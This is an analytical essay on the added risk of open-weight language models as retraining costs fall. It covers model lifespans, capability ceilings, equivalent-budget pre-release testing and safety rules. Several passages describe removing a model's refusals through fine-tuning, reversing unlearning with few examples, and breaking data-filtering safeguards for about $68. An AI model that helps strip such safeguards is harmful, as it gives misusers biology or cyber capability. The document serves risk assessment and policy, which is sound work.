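The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds beyond what other tools already allow. If a newer open model can do something dangerous, a cheaper way of teaching an old model to do it adds no marginal risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. An attacker who wants this ability has no reason to pay to train a 2023 model for months.

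Suppose an actor can first afford to give the old model a skill at time $t_{\text{old}}$, and a newer open model first has that skill at time $t_{\text{new}}$. The old model adds risk only from $t_{\text{old}}$ until $t_{\text{new}}$, so it adds none if $t_{\text{new}}$ comes first. For a small group and a $1 million improvement in general ability, $t_{\text{old}}$ is almost four years after release and $t_{\text{new}}$ is probably less than one, so the old model adds no risk from that group. A company can pay for the improvement on release day, so the old model adds risk from that company for several months.

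One weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it. Each can point to the others' models and conclude that its own release adds little, while the releases together make a dangerous skill available to everyone. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. An open release close to the frontier also shortens that time, even if a newer model overtakes it within the year.

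Nobody can withdraw the old model, so the projected cost of improving it is an upper limit on what the skill will cost. Later releases can lower that limit but can't raise it, even if every developer becomes more careful.

### How long people keep using old models

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. A classifier separated papers that used a model in their methods from those that only mentioned it. For most models, use rose after release, peaked and then fell.

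| Year of release | Years until use peaked |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 |

Trišović also measured each model's lifespan, the time its use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release, whether or not the model had open weights. The time to peak use fell 27% with each release year. If that continued, use of a model released in 2026 would peak after about seven months.

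This extrapolation is rough. Trišović had at most three years of data on the 2023 models and left out models whose use was still rising, so the true lifespans are probably longer. Citations also don't measure use outside science. Among models released before 2022, the ten that kept the most of their peak use were all base models, the raw versions that people usually fine-tune.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, as the most downloaded model with seven to nine billion weights, with 152 million downloads by May 2026. Llama 2 7B, almost three years old by then, was still in the top ten with 31 million. Because these totals are cumulative, they are weak evidence of current use. Automated tests and bots also inflate them, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for years adds only one download.

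Lambert and Brand's monthly figures are more useful. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Llama's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, though the true figure was probably slightly above zero because the data cover only the ten most used open models each month. But Llama's share of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations on Hugging Face stayed at about 10% from May 2025 to March 2026, although Meta released few new models in that time. Fine-tuning may have moved away from Llama more slowly because people with training scripts, test results and working software for it have more to redo than an OpenRouter customer, who can change models by editing a line of code.

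Old models also stay on people's machines. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) searched the public internet for computers running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own hardware. Of about 26,000 model names, half appeared on 18 days or fewer, but Llama 3 and a Mistral model appeared on 360 of the 362 days. Many owners apparently install a common model and leave it alone. This shows the models remain available, but not how much people use them or whether anyone is improving them.

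Whether people go on fine-tuning a particular model is hard to predict. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, adapted an equation for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tuned versions of a model $t$ months after release is

$$c(t) = e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The fitness $\lambda$ sets the eventual total, the immediacy $\mu$ sets how soon the versions appear, and the longevity $\sigma$ sets how long they keep appearing. Many models have a $\lambda$ of about 1 or less, which means fewer than two fine-tuned versions ever. The most common values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are near 0 and 0.1, and a model with both would get nearly all its versions within six weeks. Of the 4,121 base models, 52 (1.26%) accounted for 80%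 of all fine-tuned versions. Most open models therefore never have a long useful life, and whether anyone will still improve an old model matters mainly for a few famous ones.

The equation doesn't forecast well from early data. From 20 days of downloads, Bhandari and colleagues expected DeepSeek's R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million in May 2026, 16 months after the model's release.

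### What could keep an old model useful

Newer models may be too large for individuals' hardware. But developers have so far kept releasing small ones too, and they have good reason to. Models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

Developers could also stop releasing weights. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. The supply of new open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 69% of new fine-tuned versions and adaptations in February 2026, so a policy change at one company or in Beijing could considerably slow the release of new models. However, the lag hardly changed over three years, averaging three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in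 early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Developers may also keep releasing weights but make their models less capable in dangerous fields, for example by leaving certain biology texts out of the pre-training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers release models openly only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. They also point out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Such precautions therefore make old models more valuable to an attacker only if nearly all developers take them.

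### Does a fixed model have a ceiling?

A model's size limits what it can learn, so there must be some level of capability that no amount of training will take it past. It is much harder to find out what that level is.

Qwen2.5-32B comes close to a natural experiment, because several teams tried to improve it within about six months of its release. Epoch AI's data include their scores on GPQA Diamond:

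| Model | Release | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point | September 2024 | 47% |
| DeepSeek's version, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 62% |
| s1-32B, from Stanford and others | January 2025 | 60% |
| s1.1-32B, its successor | February 2025 | 64% |
| QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own | March 2025 | 59% |

The teams used different methods and very different amounts of data, but all scored between 59% and 64%, so the old model seems to have a ceiling in the low sixties. Newer models of the same size then scored 67% and 74%.

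The evidence is weaker than it looks. The test has only 198 questions, so chance can move a score by several points. QwQ-32B scored higher than the newer Qwen3-32B on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 48 to 44. The teams also used teacher models and methods from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the work with a much stronger teacher.

There is no sign yet of a limit to how much further training can improve larger models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 141 on Epoch AI's scale in September 2025. K2.5, which continued K2's pre-training and used nearly double the total training compute, scored 148 in January 2026. That gain was slightly faster than the average rate of improvement among the best open models, but it covers less than five months.

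Older models may have more room for continued pre-training than new ones. According to Epoch AI, training text per active weight in open models has grown 3.1x a year since 2022, so a model from 2023 probably learned less than its weights could hold. Using that spare capacity would take pre-training on a lot of text, at a cost closer to Job C's than to Job A's.

Further training is unlikely to keep an old model level with new ones for three years. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gained nine and seven points from it within a few months, but new open models gained nearly 40 points in less than three years. Llama 2 70B has less than a tenth as many weights as Kimi K2.6 and would need several such gains in a row to match it, and no published example comes close to that.

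### Old or new, year by year

Suppose the target is within the old model's ceiling, and the trainer wants a specialised skill that newer models have only in part. Improving the old model is worthwhile if

$$C_{\text{old}}(t) < C_{\text{new}}(t) + S(t)$$

where $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ are the costs of bringing each model to the target, and $S$ is the cost of switching, which includes retesting the product and rewriting the software around it.

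The table uses the central estimate for the $1 million job. It assumes that each year of new releases halves the gap between the best free model and the target, and that the cost of the remaining training halves with it. Both assumptions are invented, as is the $100,000 switching cost.

| Years after release | Improve the old model | Fine-tune the newest model | Newest, with switching at a constant $100,000 | Newest, with switching costs that halve every two years |
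|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $516,000 | $258,000 | $358,000 | $329,000 |
| 2 | $280,000 | $70,000 | $170,000 | $120,000 |
| 3 | $159,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $55,000 |
| 4 | $94,000 | $6,000 | $106,000 | $31,000 |
| 5 | $57,000 | $2,000 | $102,000 | $20,000 |

Someone with nothing invested in the old model is always better off with the newest one. For someone already using the old model, if switching stays expensive, keeping it becomes cheaper in the fourth year, because by then training either model costs less than switching. Cheaper training can therefore keep an old model in use for longer. But switching is mostly human work, and if AI agents reduce its cost at the same rate as that of other human work on the project, the newest model remains the better choice throughout.

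The newer model is also cheaper to run. Suppose the old model costs $100,000 a year to run at release. If rents fall 1.3x a year, that drops to about $45,000 after three years. *The Price of Progress* found that prices for open models fell 4.6x a year. At that rate, the most efficient new model would give answers of the same quality for about $1,000 a year by then. If it also had the specialised skill, the saving would cover a $100,000 switch in a little over two years.

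If the skill is general, the trainer doesn't need to fine-tune the newest model. This is the most common case, because developers compete on general tests and so build general skills into each new model.

If open releases stop, Kimi K2.6 or one of its successors would remain the best free starting point. An improvement like the one DeepSeek made to V3 would cost about $1.6 million in computing at first and, in the middle case, about $210,000 three years later. The dates for small groups and individuals would then apply in full. They would also apply in full to a single dangerous skill if every new open model leaves it out and an old model is the easiest one to teach it to.

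## How can tests before release allow for later cost declines?

A developer can allow for falling costs by testing its model with a larger budget than the people it worries about have today. To simulate someone spending $10,000 four years after release, the developer would have to spend about $51,000 now if costs fall 1.5x a year, or $810,000 if they fall 3x a year. The extra money makes up for cheaper computing, but it can't buy training methods and teacher models that will only exist four years from now.

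### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful purposes. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues ran that test at OpenAI and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They removed the model's refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

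"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it.

On average, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model from earlier in 2025. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because the models managed their time badly, misused tools or stopped too early.

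OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a little to what open models could do in biology. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

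The test shows that an attacker with about a million dollars couldn't reach "High" in August 2025 with the methods OpenAI tried. It doesn't show how much more money or progress would be enough. By the central estimate, an improvement that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $94,000 four years later (range $20,000 to $504,000). At that price, a small group in August 2029 could afford roughly what OpenAI's imagined attacker could in 2025. A company or criminal organisation with $5 million could afford what would have cost about $53 million in 2025, far beyond what the test covered.

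Those dates may be too early, because the rise in H100 rents during 2026 cancels about nine months of the middle-case saving from better methods. Attackers also can't buy skill as easily as computing power. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

### Testing with a future actor's budget

The equivalent budget is the amount a tester must spend today to match what an actor with budget $B$ could do $t$ years later. If costs fall by a factor of $g$ each year, it is

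$$B_{\text{test}} = B \times g^{t}$$

For four years after release this gives:

| Actor's budget in year four | Costs fall 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $51,000 | $810,000 | $100 million |
| $100,000 | $506,000 | $8.1 million | $1 billion |
| $5 million | $25 million | $405 million | $50 billion |

The same formula gives the size of the later budget that a past test covered. A test with $1 million of computing covers an actor with $198,000 in year four if costs fall 1.5x a year, $12,300 if they fall 3x and $100 if they fall 10x. By the central estimate, costs fall 10.6-fold over four years, so covering an actor with $10,000 in year four takes a test of about $106,000.

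The test budget depends far more on the assumed rate of cost decline than on the assumed attacker. Raising the rate from 1.5x to 10x increases the budget for the $10,000 actor about 2,000-fold. But the 10x rate applies to building new models, and at that rate an attacker would do better to build or download a new model than to improve the old one. A test of fixed weights should therefore use a rate between 1.5x and 3x, though the budget still varies 16-fold across that range.

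Tests should also allow for the model becoming cheaper to run. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking contest problems. They think needing that many tries would deter someone who is attacking live systems and wants to avoid notice, but not necessarily a well-funded group working out of sight. If the cost of running a model falls 3x a year, 367 tries in four years will cost about as much as four or five do now.

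### What extra money can't buy

A tester can rent more GPUs and buy more teacher output today, but can't use training methods that haven't been invented yet. An attacker in the fourth year after release may be able to teach the model a skill that no amount of RL can teach it now. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and a tester working before those techniques were invented would have missed the gains.

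Better teachers are an even bigger gap in these tests. In Job A, each doubling of the number of examples added about 2.4 points. Spending 81 times as much would pay for a little over six doublings, which would add about 15 points if the pattern continued. It probably wouldn't, because the students could barely outperform their teachers. A stronger teacher in year four could take the student past that limit with far fewer examples.

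Returns to spending also diminish in other ways. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of their biology model answer each question and took the most common answer, but adding more copies didn't help. In cybersecurity, supervised training on a stronger internal model's solutions and several ways of choosing among attempts each added at most four percentage points. When scores stop rising, the model may have reached its ceiling or the testers may have run out of good methods, and they can't tell which by spending more.

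Developers of closed models can anticipate some later cost declines in their tests. OpenAI used its best internal RL methods, which outsiders didn't have, so it was testing for an attacker ahead of the public state of the art. A developer could also use an unreleased model as the teacher. But open models were only about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, so an internal lead probably accounts for months of cost declines, or perhaps a year, not four years.

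Testing with an equivalent budget can also overstate the risk. A developer that spends $810,000 on a test assigns experienced engineers to it, while the actor who spends $10,000 in year four may have none. If that actor's agents can't keep a large RL run going, the actor will get less out of the model than the test showed was possible.

Testing at several budgets would be more useful than testing at one. Suppose a developer spends $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $3 million, and only the last run reaches a dangerous level. A group with $100,000 would reach that level after 8.4 years if costs fall 1.5x a year, 5.5 years at 1.85x (roughly the central estimate) and 3.1 years at 3x. Readers could substitute their own rate, and correct the date later if chip prices or methods changed unexpectedly. Wallace and colleagues plot how one biology score rose during training, but against training steps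 instead of dollars.

### How much time a safeguard buys

A developer can also make retraining more expensive. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a harmful improvement by $k$, it delays every actor by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

A tenfold increase in the cost of improving a model can delay an actor by 5.7 years if costs fall 1.5x a year, 2.1 years at 3x and 1.0 year at 10x. A hundredfold increase doubles these delays. The delay is the same for all actors who couldn't already afford the job, but raising the cost from $7 to $70 doesn't delay anyone with $10,000.

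Most existing safeguards for open models add very little cost. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, says that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. It describes filtering the pre-training data as more robust, because the model never learns the material.

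O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about hazardous areas of biology. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of them. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models lost no measurable general ability, but they did much worse on factual questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

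O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (single adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Casper and colleagues report that the best of those safeguards last only several hundred steps when independent teams attack them.

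In dollars this is much less impressive. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which costs $68 at $2 an hour. Casper and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, they write, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. (Several people worked on both papers, so this isn't a rival team belittling the result.)

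The $68 that O'Brien and colleagues' attack cost is a lower limit on the cost of breaking the safeguard, because the filtering was still working when the attack ended. A larger model would cost more to attack, and nobody has published the cost at which filtering fails. But if the cost of breaking the safeguard falls threefold each year, it would have to be $810,000 at release, about 12,000 times the cost of that attack, to keep out an actor with $10,000 for four years.

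The cost of data may matter more than the cost of computing. An attacker needs suitable text as well as GPUs, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle getting that text is. If filtering mainly forces attackers to collect or write material by hand, it raises the cost that falls most slowly. If the cost of that work halves every two years, a tenfold increase would take about 6.6 years to reverse. It would take less time if later teacher models could write the missing text.

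Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies, for example through a search tool. Another type of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents. They point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can also find it without the model, so the model may add little.

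OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering. It roughly halved the text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude that results depend on how developers filter, and that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic. They also question how much it can help in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

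### What current rules require

At least 12 AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions they plan to use as their models improve. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the elements they share include thresholds at which a capability becomes too dangerous without new precautions, security to prevent theft of the weights, and safeguards on access to the model and on the model itself. After an open release, theft protection and access limits no longer apply, and anyone can try to train away the model's own safeguards. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mostly on the thresholds, which must also allow for later improvement.

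The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses later improvements more explicitly. It is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Safeguards must be robust enough against fine-tuning for the way the developer plans to release the model. The code also lists forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and computing use among the evidence developers can gather.

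The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" to the risk, without giving a size. Under the code, developers review their frameworks at least once a year, considering how they expect people to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. In the central estimate, costs fall a little under twofold in the first year and more than tenfold in four years, so a margin that is right for one year would be much too small for four. If risks turn out to be unacceptable, the remedies include withdrawing or recalling the model, but this doesn't work for weights that people have already downloaded.

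Two other requirements in the code could help account for falling costs. Developers must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. For an open model, one such condition could be that the cost of a particular improvement falls below a set amount, such as $100,000. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must also match the capabilities of potential misusers, including by fine-tuning, under the code's testing appendix. If that covers future misusers as well as today's, it already amounts to an equivalent-budget test.

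Somebody would have to keep the forecasts up to date. In a statement published with the safety chapter, the experts who led its drafting complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and asked for a dedicated foresight unit (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*, online edition).

Tse and colleagues designed their November 2026 framework for open-weight models. They want lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor or restrict the use of an open model after release. They distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a developer's. They judge a model by what the last kind could get out of it through fine-tuning.

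Testing a model against well-resourced attackers covers much of the later decline in cost, because if the strongest attacker can't make the model dangerous, weaker attackers who later reach the same abilities can't either. But by the fourth year after release, the strongest attackers will also have better methods, better teacher models and cheaper computing, and Tse and colleagues don't set a numerical margin for that. They want developers to repeat tests after they change the training data, methods, model design, tools or form of release. They don't list a fall in the cost of retraining an old model as a reason to retest, although they do recommend reviewing thresholds periodically as capabilities accumulate across releases.

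They also recommend releasing a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then opening access through its own service, and publishing the weights only after the safety tests were complete. This gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't change how much others can improve the model once the weights are out.

### The case against large margins

Some people think safety margins of this kind would do more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. Its author objects to restrictions based on speculative projections. The same objection applies to the equivalent-budget table, where the equivalent budget for a $10,000 actor ranges from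 $51,000 to $100 million depending on a rate that nobody has measured directly.

The commentary also objects to treating the model as the only line of defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. These defences can improve after release, while the safeguards inside the weights stay the same. A developer that allows for four years of cheaper attacks but no improvement in defences will overestimate the danger. Tse and colleagues partly accept this, because their thresholds depend on how well a society can absorb harm, but they assess that ability at release.

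Closing models also has drawbacks. If the best models are all closed, users depend on a few suppliers whose models they can't inspect or adapt. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 300,000 modified versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. Large margins would also burden small developers most. An $810,000 test would cost less than 1% of a development budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, but more than half of what Prime Intellect spent on computing for INTELLECT-3.

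Margins may also be larger than necessary for general skills. If a newer open model will offer the same ability within a year, the old release adds risk for only that year, and a margin of about two would cover it by the central estimate. Larger margins matter for dangerous skills that newer models lack. Small risks can add up over several releases, so Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

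The commentary claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, a premise that has held up poorly. Epoch AI's October 2026 report of an open model's cheap attacks on Firefox is the specific kind of evidence the commentary called for, though it doesn't establish how much harm will follow and doesn't carry over to biology.

The two sides are closer on testing than on restrictions. The commentary accepts that governments might require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. An equivalent-budget test would fit within those requirements without forbidding anything. If a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute paid for the larger runs, small developers could release their models without paying for them.
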